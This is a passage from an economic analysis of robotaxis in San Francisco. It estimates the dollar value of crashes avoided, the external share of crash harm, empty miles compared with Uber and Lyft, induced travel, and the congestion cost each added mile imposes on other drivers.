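| Death | 1 | $14,200,000 | $1,606,644 |

Crash records rarely contain a medical diagnosis. A police officer at the roadside puts each person into a broad injury category, and some people recorded as unhurt turn out to have injuries. In its guidance for federal transportation grant applicants, USDOT (2024) therefore calculates an average dollar value for each police category, weighted by the probability of each medical severity. The last column of the next table raises those averages by 7.6 percent to match the increase in the value of a statistical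 life from $13.2 million to $14.2 million.

| Police category | Value in 2023 dollars | Value at $14.2 million per life |
|---|---|---|
| Killed | $13,200,000 | $14,200,000 |
| Incapacitating injury | $1,254,700 | $1,350,000 |
| Non-incapacitating injury | $246,900 | $266,000 |
| Possible injury | $118,000 | $127,000 |
| Injured, severity unknown | $229,800 | $247,000 |
| No injury | $5,300 | $5,700 |

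Values from different years are easy to mix by mistake. According to USDOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), the department updated its guidance again in December 2025, and that edition uses $13.7 million per life in 2024 dollars.

An analyst could also easily use a value meant for other vehicles. FMCSA values a truck crash with no injuries at $49,398, including the delay it causes, while USDOT's general value for a crash that only damages property is $9,500.

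### From crashes avoided to cents per mile

The money value of the crashes avoided per mile is their number multiplied by the value of each crash. Through March 2026, Waymo's cars avoided 47 crashes with a serious injury or death, or 0.21 per million miles. If each such crash does $1 million of harm, the cars avoid $210,000 of harm per million miles, or 21 cents a mile. With the June figures (55 fewer crashes over 271.3 million miles), the result is 20 cents.

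A realistic calculation needs a separate value for each severity and must count each crash only once. FMCSA classifies each crash by its worst injury and then counts everyone hurt in it, so a crash that kills one person and disables another is one fatal crash with two victims. But Waymo's categories overlap, so its 841 avoided injury crashes through June include the 55 serious ones, which leaves 786 with lesser injuries.

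USDOT values a fatal crash at $14.8 million, which covers the average of 1.09 deaths per fatal crash and the injuries to others. Using the current value of a statistical life raises this to $15.9 million. A crash with an incapacitating injury but no death comes to about $1.4 million, including a small amount for other people's injuries.

About 90 percent of the injuries below "serious" that Blincoe and colleagues counted were minor and the rest were moderate, so the average value is 0.9 × $42,600 + 0.1 × $667,400, or about $105,000 per injury. An average injury crash hurts 1.43 people, so the total is about $150,000 per crash.

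The table's row for deaths is based on the human rate of one fatal crash per 45 million miles, or 0.022 per million, and on the assumption that robotaxis avoid nearly all such crashes, in line with their reduction in serious injuries. The other rows use Waymo's figures through June.

| Worst injury | Value per crash | Avoided per million miles, all cities | Cents per mile | Avoided per million miles, San Francisco | Cents per mile |
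|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death (assumed) | $15.9 million | 0.02 | 32 | 0.02 | 32 |
| Serious injury | $1.4 million | 0.18 | 25 | 0.36 | 50 |
| Lesser injury | $150,000 | 2.90 | 44 | 5.67 | 85 |
| Total | | 3.1 | 101 | 6.0 | 167 |

By these figures, a robotaxi avoids $1.67 of harm for each mile it drives in San Francisco in place of a human driver. Half of that comes from lesser injuries, which are the hardest to value. If 5 percent of these injuries were moderate instead of 10 percent, the total would fall by 25 cents. If robotaxis prevented half as many deaths as the table assumes, the total would fall by 16 cents. Every value in the table scales with the value of a statistical life, so raising or lowering that value by 40 percent changes the total to $2.34 or $1.00.

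The insurance institute found a much smaller effect in San Francisco, a 35 percent reduction, but it counted a different class of crash, including those that hurt nobody. The reduction amounts to 0.84 fewer crashes per million miles, and it would be wrong to multiply that figure by the value of a serious injury. It combines 0.96 fewer injury crashes with 0.12 more crashes without a recorded injury, and that increase may come only from the gaps in California's police records.

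USDOT's average for an injury crash, adjusted to the current value of a statistical life, is $354,000. This is higher than the $150,000 above because it includes serious injuries. With the same allowance for deaths as before, the saving is 0.02 × $15.9 million + 0.94 × $354,000 per million miles, or about 65 cents a mile. The extra crashes without injuries reduce it by about a tenth of a cent. The saving in San Francisco based on the institute's data is therefore about two fifths of the saving based on Waymo's data, but it is still large compared with the cost of running a car.

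### How much of the harm is external

These totals include harm to everyone, but only part of it belongs in external cost.

A rider chooses the car and accepts its risks, so an injury to the rider is not an external cost. A safer ride still benefits the rider, and that benefit belongs on the separate line for riders, next to waiting time. An Uber driver's own injuries are part of the private cost of the ride. The earlier estimate of that cost valued the driver's time at what another job would pay, which leaves out the risk of injury unless the other job is equally dangerous.

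Waymo's breakdown by crash type gives a rough idea of how much harm falls on people outside the car. Of the 707 injury crashes avoided through March, 156 (22 percent) involved pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. Another 58 (8 percent) involved only one vehicle, and the people hurt in those crashes are usually inside it. Most of the other 70 percent were collisions between vehicles. If the injuries in those are split evenly between the two vehicles, 57 percent of the harm falls on people outside the car.

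Liability insurance pays for some of that harm, and its premiums are already included in private cost. Blincoe and colleagues found that private insurers pay 54 percent of the economic costs of crashes, victims 23 percent, taxpayers 9 percent, and others, such as motorists stuck in the resulting traffic, about 14 percent. Economic costs are a quarter of the total harm, so the insurers' 54 percent covers about 13 percent of the total. Insurers also pay some victims for pain and suffering, which raises their share. But part of what insurers pay comes from health and collision policies, which the ride provider may not have bought.

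If liability insurance pays for 30 percent of the harm to people outside the car, which is a guess, the external share is 0.57 × 0.70, or 40 percent. The external saving in San Francisco is then about 67 cents a mile with Waymo's data and 26 cents with the institute's.

Insurance probably covers the smallest share of the harm when injuries are worst. Blincoe and colleagues cite considerable evidence that it does not adequately cover such injuries. California requires ordinary drivers to carry only $30,000 of cover for each person they injure, while an incapacitating injury does $1.35 million of harm. Smith and Wansley favor minimums that reflect the true cost of injury, and they note that states such as California already require more insurance from developers of self-driving cars than from ordinary owners. Higher minimums shift harm from external cost to private cost, but the total stays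 the same as long as the analyst counts that harm only once.

For robotaxis, the risk of counting injury costs twice is serious. The earlier guess of $27 a day for insurance comes to about 16 cents a mile at 20 rides a day. At the values above, nonfatal injuries in Waymo's San Francisco crashes cost about 13 cents a mile. If the premiums pay for most of those injuries, adding the 13 cents to the robotaxi's social cost would count most of it twice.

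### Why paying for one's own mistakes is not enough

Even perfect liability insurance would leave an external cost. Suppose a careless driver hits a careful one and does $10,000 of harm, all of which the careless driver's insurer pays for. The careful driver pays nothing, even though none of the harm would have happened if that driver had stayed at home.

Aaron Edlin and Pinar Karaca-Mandic measured this effect in *The Accident Externality from Driving* (2006) by comparing insurance costs and traffic density across American states and over time. They estimated that one additional driver in California raised other people's insurance costs by $1,725 to $3,239 a year. The effect was small in states with little traffic. At 12,000 miles a year, the California estimate comes to 14 to 27 cents a mile in 1990s prices. It covers only what insurers pay, so any losses victims bear themselves would add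 to it.

This is why a crash count should ignore fault. For the same reason, an induced trip or an empty mile adds to other people's crash costs however well the car drives. A robotaxi that replaces an Uber mile for mile adds no traffic, so only the difference between the two crash rates matters for that trip. But an analyst who applies the per-mile saving to every car in a city will count each two-car crash twice.

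Other economists arrive at much lower external costs. Ian Parry, Margaret Walls and Winston Harrington, in *Automobile Externalities and Policies* (2007), reviewed the research and used 3 cents a mile for the United States as a whole. They treated injuries to pedestrians and cyclists as external and drivers' injuries to themselves as internal. Collisions between cars were harder to classify, because one more car gives the others something to hit but may also slow them down, which makes crashes less severe.

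USDOT uses an even lower figure, 1.8 cents per urban mile for cars and other light vehicles. It relies on a federal estimate that only 10 percent of their crash costs are external. With that share, the saving in San Francisco would be 17 cents a mile using Waymo's data and 7 cents using the institute's.

An external share of 10 percent looks too low for this comparison. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists account for 22 percent of the injury crashes Waymo avoided. If insurance pays for 30 percent of the harm to them, about 15 percent is external before counting anyone in another car. But 40 percent is too high if motorists as a group accept the risks they impose on one another. A range of 15 to 40 percent gives an external saving of 25 to 67 cents a mile with Waymo's data and 10 to 26 cents with the institute's. Over eight miles of driving, the saving is about 80 cents to $5.40, enough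 to decide many comparisons between a robotaxi and an Uber.

Delay caused by crashes is also an external cost, but a small one. Blincoe and colleagues estimate it at about $1,200 for each person with a minor injury, so avoiding six injury crashes per million miles saves other motorists about one cent a mile. It belongs either here or with the other costs of delay, not both.

### Does every life have the same value?

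People with higher incomes will pay more to reduce their risk of death. An analyst could therefore put a higher value on preventing a death in San Francisco than in a poorer city, or on preventing a software engineer's death than a janitor's. USDOT uses one national average for everyone, partly out of concern for how benefits are distributed among income groups.

The department does raise the value as incomes grow. The $9.1 million it used for 2012 is worth about $12 million in 2023 dollars, but its value for 2023 was $13.2 million, and most of the difference reflects higher real incomes. It is arguably inconsistent to adjust for income over time but not between people living at the same time. Still, a single value is easier to defend for a public decision, because a city that varied the value by income would find that robotaxis do less good in poor neighborhoods simply because the people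 they avoid hitting there have less money.

Age raises a similar problem. An analyst who values years of life instead of lives gives less weight to the death of an 80-year-old than to that of a 20-year-old. This could lower the estimated benefit of robotaxis if the pedestrians they save are mostly old.

### Is harm by a machine worse?

Some people would rather take a larger risk from a human driver than a smaller one from software. An analyst can calculate how strong this preference would have to be to cancel a robotaxi's safety advantage. If a robotaxi does 18 percent of a human driver's harm, people would have to mind each injury it causes about 5.6 times as much as one caused by a human driver. If it reduces injuries by 76 percent, as the institute found in San Francisco, the multiple is about 4.2.

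Those multiples assume that people object to every crash involving a robotaxi. The institute's researchers thought the robotaxi was clearly or possibly at fault in 10 of 64 crashes. If people object only to crashes where the robotaxi is at fault, the multiple rises from 5.6 to about 30.

The reason for the preference determines whether to count it at all. Pedestrians who feel anxious near driverless cars bear a real external cost, even if the cars never hit them. But if someone dislikes robotaxis because they mistakenly believe the cars crash more often, adding a penalty to the calculation would count that mistake as a cost.

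### A failure of the whole fleet

Human drivers rarely make the same mistake at the same moment, but robotaxis in a fleet run the same software, so a bad update or a successful cyberattack could affect thousands of them at once. Waymo's trouble with construction zones, for example, led California to bar all the company's driverless cars from freeways.

The simplest way to price such a failure is to multiply its probability by its harm. Waymo's fleet drives roughly 210 million miles a year. If there were a 1 percent chance each year of a fault that killed 50 people, the expected loss would be 0.01 × 50 × $14.2 million, or $7.1 million a year, which is 3.4 cents a mile. A 10 percent chance would raise the loss to 34 cents a mile and cancel the whole saving from fewer deaths in the table above.

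Crash statistics are little help in choosing between an annual risk of 1 percent and one of 10 percent, because their error ranges are calculated as if crashes were independent. Waymo has carried the public in driverless cars for about six years without a disaster of this kind, but even if the risk were 10 percent a year, the chance of six years without one would be 53 percent. Better evidence would come from how the company tests its updates, whether it releases them to a few cars first, and how fast it can stop the fleet.

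Under the value of a statistical life, 50 deaths at once count the same as 50 separate deaths, and the victims' families lose as much either way. But a single disaster may do additional damage by overwhelming hospitals and leaving a city that relies on robotaxis without them for weeks. An analyst who wants to include those losses should estimate them directly instead of raising the value of each life.

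Insurers can predict the total cost of thousands of unrelated crashes, but one failure across a fleet could produce all the claims in a single day. An insurer has to hold capital against that possibility and charge the taxi company for it, which makes it a private cost. The company has to pay any claims above the policy's limit from its own funds. Alphabet could afford $710 million if the courts held it responsible for its subsidiary. A start-up might go bankrupt, leaving much of the victims' harm uncompensated.

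## Counting all the miles behind each trip

To turn costs per mile into costs per ride, an analyst needs to know how far the robotaxi drives for each ride, including its empty miles, and how far somebody would have driven if the robotaxi had not been available.

### The three reporting periods

Companies that carry passengers in driverless cars in California must report to the state's Public Utilities Commission every quarter (CPUC, *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*). The reports divide miles into three periods. In Period 1, the car is waiting for a request or moving to a better place to wait. In Period 2, it is driving to a pickup, and in Period 3, it is carrying a passenger. Miles in the first two periods are empty miles.

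In September 2025, for example, Waymo's cars drove 1.96 million miles in Period 1, 0.95 million in Period 2 and 3.66 million in Period 3, for a total of 6.57 million miles, 56 percent of them with a passenger. Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California* shows nearly five million miles for the same month because it counts passenger miles, so two people sharing a one-mile ride add two miles. Dividing passenger miles by vehicle miles would give 72 percent, which is easy to mistake for the share of miles driven with a passenger.

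### What Waymo's filings show

Abdelhalim found that Waymo's cars had a passenger aboard for about 54 percent of the 86.3 million miles they drove in California from August 2023 to December 2025. The share rose from 36 percent in the first month as the service grew, then leveled off at 55 to 57 percent from mid-2025. Empty miles per trip fell from about 5.1 to about 2.8, and the time between rides fell to about 18 minutes, compared with an average of 28.6 minutes over the whole period.

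The table adds newer filings, which Platform Aeronaut has compiled by month. The last row uses Hubbard's figures for the third quarter of 2026, which do not separate waiting from driving to a pickup.

| Quarter | Trips | Waiting miles per trip | Pickup miles per trip | Miles with a passenger per trip | Share of miles with a passenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 1.50 million | 2.2 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 50% |
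| October to December 2025 | 3.75 million | 2.0 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 56% |
| January to March 2026 | 3.91 million | 1.9 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 57% |
| April to June 2026 | 4.22 million | 1.8 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 59% |
| July to September 2026 | 4.08 million | 3.9 for both | | 4.25 | 52% |

In July a Waymo spokesman said in Streetsblog's *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo' Traffic* (2026) that the company's empty driving in California was "decreasing over time" as it used its fleet more efficiently. The filings up to June support his claim. But over the next three months, empty miles per trip rose by more than 40 percent, to well above their level in late 2024. The fleet may have grown faster than demand, since Waymo was adding cars nationwide while its California trips fell by 3 percent. One quarter is too short to establish a trend, so an analyst should probably test both 52 and 59 percent.

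The earlier improvement is also smaller than it looks. Empty miles per trip had fallen to 2.9 by December 2023, four months after the launch, and were still 2.9 in December 2025. The share of miles with a passenger rose from 48 to 57 percent over those two years because the average ride grew from 2.7 to 3.8 miles.

If each ride involves about 2.9 empty miles regardless of its length, short rides within San Francisco take more driving per mile with a passenger than longer rides do. A 2.5-mile ride would take 5.4 miles of driving, or 2.2 miles for each mile with a passenger. A six-mile ride would take 8.9 miles, or 1.5 for each. But requests are closer together in San Francisco than in the suburbs, which should reduce empty driving there. Waymo has had the local figures redacted, so outsiders can't tell which effect is larger.

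The number of passengers per trip is less reliable than the mileage. It rose from 1.26 in March 2026 to 1.56 in April. Groups of riders are unlikely to have grown that much in a month, so Waymo may have changed how it counts passengers. Comparing cost per trip avoids this problem. Comparing cost per passenger mile would make robotaxis look about 20 percent cheaper in April than in March, even if only the counting had changed.

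Newer services drive a larger share of their miles empty. Platform Aeronaut puts Zoox's empty share in California at 75 percent in January 2026 and 57 percent in June, when Zoox gave only 13,386 rides. Those shares resemble Waymo's in its first few months, and Zoox may well improve in the same way, but an analyst shouldn't apply Waymo's ratio to Zoox yet.

### Why the cars drive empty

Many people expected robotaxis to drive empty much less than this, because one company controls the whole fleet and can send each car where it expects the next request. David Zipper says in Streetsblog's *Why, Robot* that industry insiders had assured him empty driving would fall to very low levels.

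Abdelhalim offers one explanation in the same article. Robotaxis start from a depot and have to spread out across the city, while Uber drivers start from their homes, which are already spread out. Robotaxis also have to return to the depot to charge. According to *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge*, Waymo's San Francisco service has relied mainly on one depot on Toland Street, in the southeast of the city, while demand is highest around the Financial District.

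A rough calculation suggests that trips to the depot account for only a small part of the empty miles. Waymo's cars average about 190 miles a day. A Jaguar with a 250-mile range that charges from 20 to 80 percent gains 150 miles per charge, so it needs about 1.25 visits a day. If the depot is four miles away, the round trips add ten miles a day, or about 5 percent of the car's driving. The other empty miles, over a third of all miles, come from driving to pickups and moving around between requests.

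The cars were probably parked for much of the time between rides. Between April and June 2026, they drove 2.7 empty miles in an average gap of 17 minutes, an average speed of only about 10 mph. Streetsblog reports that researchers at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans estimated that Waymo's cars in California spend 58 percent of their empty time in a parking space. The researchers also estimated that each 1 percent reduction in parked time would increase empty driving by 1.5 percent.

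Arielle Fleisher, who manages policy research at Waymo, argues in Streetsblog's *Waymo Speaks* (2026) that the company has a strong incentive to cut empty miles because it pays for them, whereas Uber and Lyft leave those costs to their drivers. Waymo does have that incentive, but the contrast is weaker than it sounds, because drivers who pay for their own gas also have a reason to park. Fleisher herself cites San Francisco's transportation authority, which found that ride-hailing drivers park for an average of ten minutes between rides.

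Neither Waymo nor the driver pays for all the harm their driving does to other people. On the earlier guesses, electricity and wear cost Waymo about 22 cents a mile. If an empty mile does another 40 cents of harm to others (an invented figure), Waymo counts only about a third of the full cost when it decides whether to move a car. Moving the car also benefits Waymo, because the next customer will wait less.

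Waymo's preferred remedy is to let cars wait at the curb. Autofleet describes a simulation that Waymo funded and academic researchers ran with Autofleet's software. In the model, 1,700 robotaxis gave 68,000 rides a day in San Francisco. Banning curbside waiting increased their total driving by nearly 60 percent, or more than 124,000 miles a day. Banning it only on residential blocks and at parking meters increased empty driving by 5.4 percent.

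Chris Kucera, a San Francisco transportation advocate, objects in Streetsblog's *Op-Ed* (2026) that the comparison is strange because the city doesn't ban waiting at the curb. Robotaxis can already use any legal space if they follow the rules and pay the meter. The size of the effect is also doubtful because the two figures for the full ban imply that the simulated cars drove only about three miles per ride without it. Waymo's real cars drove 6.7 to 8.2 miles per ride across California in 2026. Rides inside the city are shorter, but each simulated car also gave 40 rides a day, about twice as many as the real ones seem to. The model is good evidence that cars drive less when they can park between rides, but it isn't a forecast of how far a San Francisco fleet will drive.

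### How far Uber and Lyft drivers go without a passenger

To measure the same thing for human drivers, Alejandro Henao signed up with both Uber and Lyft and drove around Denver for 14 weeks in the fall of 2016. *Impacts of Ridesourcing on VMT, Parking Demand, Transportation Equity, and Travel Behavior* (Henao, Marshall and Janson, 2019) reports that he gave 416 rides and drove 4,951 miles, 2,930 of them with a passenger. He drove empty for 636 miles between rides, 601 miles to pickups and 784 miles home at the end of his shifts. These empty miles were 40.8 percent of the total, a figure that researchers and companies often cite as typical of ride-hailing.

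Nearly two fifths of those empty miles were the drive home. Leaving out that drive lowers the empty share to 30 percent. Henao did not count the drive from home to the start of a shift. If it was as long as the drive home, counting both would raise the share to 49 percent. He tried to limit his empty miles by parking soon after each drop-off and refusing distant pickups, so other drivers might have a higher empty share.

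The same choice affects the other estimates. In the table, the column for app miles leaves out the commute.

| Service | Empty share of app miles | Empty share including the drive home |
|---|---|---|
| Denver, one driver, 2016 | 30% | 41% |
| RideAustin, 1.49 million trips, 2016–17 | 38% | 49% |
| Uber in Los Angeles | 36% | not available |
| Uber in Seattle | 45% | not available |
| Uber and Lyft in six US cities | 38–46% | not available |
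| Uber, Lyft and similar services in New York | 33% | not available |
| All ride-hailing in Toronto, 2025 | about 33% | not available |

The six-city figures come from Urbanism Next, and the New York figure comes from the Hunter College report. Henao and colleagues collected the figures for Austin, Los Angeles and Seattle.

The Toronto estimate uses the best data. *How Much Ridehail Travel Is Deadheading?* (Young, Allen and Wang, 2026) draws on records that the city requires from every ride-hailing company, covering 87 million trips in 2025. Many drivers run two apps at once, so a mile spent waiting can appear in both companies' records, but the city removes these duplicates. The records also use the same three periods as California's. Drivers had no passenger for about 48 percent of their time but only a third of their distance, because they were standing still for much of the wait. Measuring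 one service by time and the other by miles would therefore make a comparison badly wrong.

Whether to count the commute depends on what the driver would have done instead. Someone who drives in from Vallejo only to work for Uber would not otherwise have made that trip, so its harm should be counted as part of the harm from the day's rides. If the driver would have commuted just as far to another job, the rides add no commuting miles. Waymo's filings include its cars' trips to and from charging, so leaving out every Uber driver's commute would favor the human driver, while including every commute in full would favor the robotaxi.

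There is no good recent figure for San Francisco. A 2017 study estimated that only 20 percent of Uber and Lyft miles there were empty, but Henao and colleagues point out that the study counted the drive to the pickup as part of the passenger's ride and excluded trips that began or ended outside the city. Fleisher's claim that about 40 percent of miles are empty for both kinds of service is within the range of the evidence. But if Toronto is a better guide, a robotaxi with 46 percent empty miles drives 1.85 miles for each mile with a passenger and an Uber drives 1.5, so the robotaxi drives 23 percent farther.

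The Hunter College report found a smaller difference by comparing Waymo in California with Uber and Lyft in New York. For each mile with a passenger, it put empty miles at 0.71 for Waymo and 0.49 for Uber and Lyft, which makes Waymo's 45 percent higher. Streetsblog reports the difference in empty driving as 14.8 percent, but that is the difference in total miles, 1.71 against 1.49. Fleisher objects that ride requests are much closer together in New York than in California, so Waymo's cars would drive less between them in New York. She is right that the comparison mixes two places, and for the same reason New York's ratio is a poor estimate of how far an Uber drives empty in San Francisco.

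### Converting crash rates

If a car has a passenger aboard for a share s of its miles, it drives 1/s miles for each mile with a passenger. At 54 percent, it drives 1/0.54, or about 1.85, miles.

Now let r be the robotaxi's reduction in crashes per vehicle mile, s₁ the share of its miles with a passenger, and s₀ the same share for the human-driven car it replaces. For each passenger-carrying mile, the robotaxi's crashes as a fraction of the human driver's are

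(1 − r) × s₀ / s₁.

Setting s₀ to 1 gives the earlier comparison with a private car that never drives empty, where Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes becomes about 67 percent. With the insurance institute's 35 percent reduction for all crashes in San Francisco, the robotaxi has 0.65 × 1.85 = 1.20 times as many crashes as the private car for the same passenger trip, or 20 percent more.

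| Human-driven car | If robotaxis crash 82% less per vehicle mile | If robotaxis crash 35% less per vehicle mile |
|---|---|---|
| Private car, no empty miles | 67% fewer | 20% more |
| Uber, one third of miles empty | 78% fewer | 20% fewer |
| Uber, 41% of miles empty | 80% fewer | 29% fewer |

A robotaxi therefore has fewer crashes per trip than a private car only if its percentage reduction in crashes per vehicle mile is larger than the percentage of its miles driven empty. A 35 percent reduction is not enough at any of the empty shares that Waymo has reported.

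However, the gaps in California's police records described earlier make the 20 percent increase a poor estimate of extra harm. For injury crashes alone, the institute's 76 percent reduction in San Francisco becomes a 56 percent reduction after the conversion.

The sources also cover different driving. The 54 percent figure comes from the whole state through 2025, while the institute's crash data end in December 2024, when only about half of Waymo's miles had a passenger. Using 50 percent instead would raise the 20 percent increase to 30 percent. The state's mileage covers passenger service, whereas Waymo's crash statistics cover all its driverless miles, which may include some testing. Empty miles may also be more or less dangerous than occupied ones, depending on where and when the cars drive empty. A local crash rate for each reporting period would remove most of these problems, but Waymo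 doesn't publish one.

A private car also drives some extra miles, though Young and colleagues note that most estimates put searching for parking at only 5 or 6 percent of vehicle trips. An Uber may have a different crash rate from a private car. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* argues that for-hire drivers in New York City are safer than everyday drivers, which would reduce the robotaxi's advantage in the last two rows.

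The same conversion applies to dollars. The external saving of 67 cents a mile, from Waymo's San Francisco data, assumes that each robotaxi mile replaces one human-driven mile. Suppose human drivers cause 75 cents of uncompensated crash harm per mile and robotaxis cause 8 cents. For a four-mile ride, the robotaxi drives 7.4 miles and causes 59 cents of harm. An Uber that is empty for a third of its miles drives six miles and causes $4.50 of harm, while a private car drives four miles and causes $3.00. The robotaxi therefore saves $3.91 compared with the Uber and $2.41 compared with the private car. Multiplying 67 cents by the robotaxi's 7.4 miles would give $4.96, which overstates both savings.

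With the institute's smaller figure for the saving, 26 cents a mile, the human driver's harm would be about 34 cents a mile and the robotaxi's would still be about 8 cents. The four-mile ride would then save $1.45 compared with the Uber and 77 cents compared with the private car.

### The direction of the ride

The calculation so far divides the empty miles equally among rides, but some rides cause many more than others. A five-mile ride from the Financial District to the Sunset at 6 p.m. may leave the car where few people want one, so it drives five miles back empty. A ride in the opposite direction takes the car where it was needed anyway and could replace an empty trip. The average is fine for judging a whole fleet, but for one route at one hour, the analyst should ask where the car would have gone without the request.

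### Trips that put no car on the road before

A robotaxi ride adds the most driving when the rider would otherwise have walked, taken transit or stayed home. In the table's example, the robotaxi drives 7.4 miles in all to provide a four-mile ride.

| What the rider would have done | Miles of driving without the robotaxi | Miles the robotaxi adds |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, one third of miles empty | 6.0 | 1.4 |
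| Own car | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Lift from a friend who then drives home | 8.0 | −0.6 |
| Walk, cycle, stay home or take a bus that runs anyway | 0 | 7.4 |

In the earlier mix, half of robotaxi rides replaced Uber or Lyft, and the rest replaced other trips in the proportions from California's survey. If taxis drive as far as Ubers, the alternatives in that mix average 4.8 miles of driving per trip, and the robotaxi adds 2.6. If robotaxis replaced no Uber or Lyft rides, the average would be 3.5 miles, and the robotaxi would more than double the driving.

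Studies of Uber and Lyft have found increases of about that size. Henao asked his passengers how they would have traveled without either service, and 311 answered. About a third would have walked, cycled or taken transit, according to CPR News' *Two Ways Uber and Lyft Are Clogging Denver Area Streets* (2017). For each ride, he and his colleagues worked out how far someone would have driven without ride-hailing: zero if the passenger would have walked, the length of the trip plus the search for parking if the passenger would have driven, and twice the length of the trip if someone would have given the passenger a lift and then gone home. In total, ride-hailing led to 83.5 percent more driving.

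Most of that increase came from empty miles. Even if every passenger would otherwise have driven alone, driving would still have risen by 69 percent, ignoring parking. Passengers who would otherwise have walked or taken the bus pushed the total up, but others would have taken a taxi or got a lift, which also involve miles driven without the passenger. The calculation leaves out changes in car ownership, although 13 percent of respondents said they owned fewer cars because of ride-hailing.

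The transportation consultant Bruce Schaller found a larger effect for San Francisco. *Ride-Hailing Drastically Increases Vehicle Miles Traveled* (Brasuell, 2021) reports his estimate that ride-hailing raised its users' vehicle miles by 118 percent there, compared with 97 percent in Chicago and 114 percent in New York.

Using the figures above, an additional robotaxi ride, meaning one that replaces no other car trip, adds 59 cents of crash harm to others. A ride that replaces an Uber prevents $3.91 of harm using Waymo's data, or $1.45 using the institute's. It would therefore take between two and seven additional rides to cancel the crash benefit of one replaced Uber. This comparison does not include the delay that additional rides cause.

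### The chauffeur experiment

Mustapha Harb and colleagues (2018), in *Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles*, tested how much more people might travel if they no longer had to drive. Since nobody could buy a self-driving car, they gave households in the San Francisco Bay Area a free chauffeur for 60 hours over seven days. The chauffeur could take people places or run errands without them, as a self-driving car might. The researchers tracked 13 people before, during and after that week, and also surveyed and interviewed them. The group included young adults, families and retired people.

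Vehicle miles rose by 83 percent in the chauffeur week. The similarity to Henao's figure is a coincidence. People made more trips, especially long trips and evening trips, and the chauffeur did a substantial part of the driving without any of them in the car.

The direction of the result is believable, but an average over 13 people could change a lot with two or three different participants. The study also had no separate group without a chauffeur. A free week encourages people to fit in visits and errands they would otherwise have spread over a month, though checking the week afterward detects some of this. A later experiment with 43 households around Sacramento found a 60 percent increase, more than half of it with no household member aboard, which makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke.

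Price is the larger problem with applying the experiment to robotaxis. The chauffeur was free and stood in for a self-driving car that the household owned. A robotaxi rider in San Francisco pays around $20 per ride, which discourages most of the errands people would send a free car to do. The results therefore apply better to privately owned self-driving cars than to Waymo today. They would become more relevant to robotaxis if competition brought fares down to a few dollars.

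The same distinction applies to much of the research on future traffic. In UT Arlington's *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag* (2026), Naz and Mattingly worry about people moving farther from work and about where commuters will send their cars during the day. Their review of 25 studies found that both shared and private self-driving cars increased driving on average. In *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?*, Riggs (2026) replies that most of those studies are simulations, and that the increase is partly a result of many of them assuming travel becomes cheaper and less tiring. He cites the fall in Waymo's empty share from about 63 to 44 percent as evidence that real fleets adapt.

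Riggs is right that a model can't show how people will behave if its author has assumed that behavior. But we can't infer from the share of miles Waymo's cars drive empty how their passengers would otherwise have traveled. A fleet that drove no empty miles would still add four miles of traffic whenever someone took a four-mile ride instead of the bus.

### Demand in San Francisco since Waymo arrived

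Waymo's California trips grew from about 73,000 in December 2023 to 1.26 million in December 2025, though much of that growth was in Los Angeles. The customer receipts and Uber's statement to investors described earlier suggest that many Waymo rides are additional to Uber's, but they don't show how those riders would otherwise have traveled. Cities can't easily find out, because their staff rarely have the data to judge how robotaxis affect traffic, according to *Robotaxis Aren’t Coming, They’re Here* (2026), published by NACTO, an association of city transportation officials.

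Uber and Lyft accounted for as much as 13.4 percent of all vehicle miles in San Francisco County, according to the six-city analysis. If robotaxis replaced all those rides and drove 23 percent farther for each, total driving in the county would rise by roughly 3 percent. If they also added 50 percent more rides by attracting people who would have walked, taken transit or stayed home, the increase would be roughly 11 percent.

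## Putting a money value on delay and blocked streets

A robotaxi delays other people by adding to traffic as it drives and by stopping where other vehicles need to pass. An analyst who knows when and where the car drives can estimate the delay from added traffic using its mileage, but needs a record of its stops to price the delay they cause.

### What one more car costs the others

On a busy road, each car slows all the others a little. Traffic engineers often describe this with the formula

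T = T₀ (1 + α (V/C)^β),

where T is the time it takes to drive a mile, T₀ is the time on an empty road, V is the number of cars per hour and C is the road's capacity. The constants α and β vary with the type of road.

If V cars each take T minutes to drive the mile, they take V × T minutes in total. Another car increases that total by T, its own driver's time, plus V × dT/dV, the extra time for everyone else. (The term dT/dV is the rise in T when V rises by one.) With the formula above, the extra time for everyone else works out to β(T − T₀). One more car therefore costs the other drivers β times as much delay as its own driver suffers. If w is the value of an hour's delay to an average vehicle, then for each mile

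marginal congestion cost = w × β × (T − T₀).

The US Department of Transportation values an hour of personal travel at half the median household's hourly income. It values business travel more highly, and the average across both was $21.10 an hour per person in its late 2024 guidance. If the average vehicle carries 1.5 people, w is about $32.

On main streets in downtown San Francisco, evening rush-hour traffic averages about 12 mph, or five minutes a mile, according to the county transportation authority's latest traffic report, SFCTA's *Congestion Management Program 2025* (2025). If such a street runs at 15 mph, or four minutes a mile, when it is nearly empty, each driver loses one minute a mile at rush hour. (Because of traffic lights, the average was only 13 mph even in spring 2021, when many offices were still closed.) With β at 4, the traditional textbook value, one more car delays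 the others by a total of four minutes for each mile it drives, which is worth $2.13.

At midnight the street might carry a third as many cars. Delay rises with the fourth power of traffic, so it falls to 1/81 of its rush-hour level. Each mile driven by one more car then delays the others by about three seconds, worth 2.6 cents.

A single average would hide this difference. Parry, Walls and Harrington's review of driving's external costs, cited earlier, used 5 cents a mile for congestion across the United States. That is about twice the midnight figure here and a fortieth of the rush-hour one. The table applies both San Francisco figures to the extra driving from the four-mile robotaxi ride in the previous section.

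| What the rider would have done | Miles the robotaxi adds | Delay to others, rush hour | Delay to others, midnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | 1.4 | $2.98 | 4 cents |
| Own car | 3.4 | $7.24 | 9 cents |
| Walk, cycle, stay home or take the bus | 7.4 | $15.76 | 19 cents |

At rush hour, the delay could cancel most of the crash savings from replacing an Uber, but at midnight it hardly matters. Those savings were $3.91 with Waymo's data and $1.45 with the insurance institute's.

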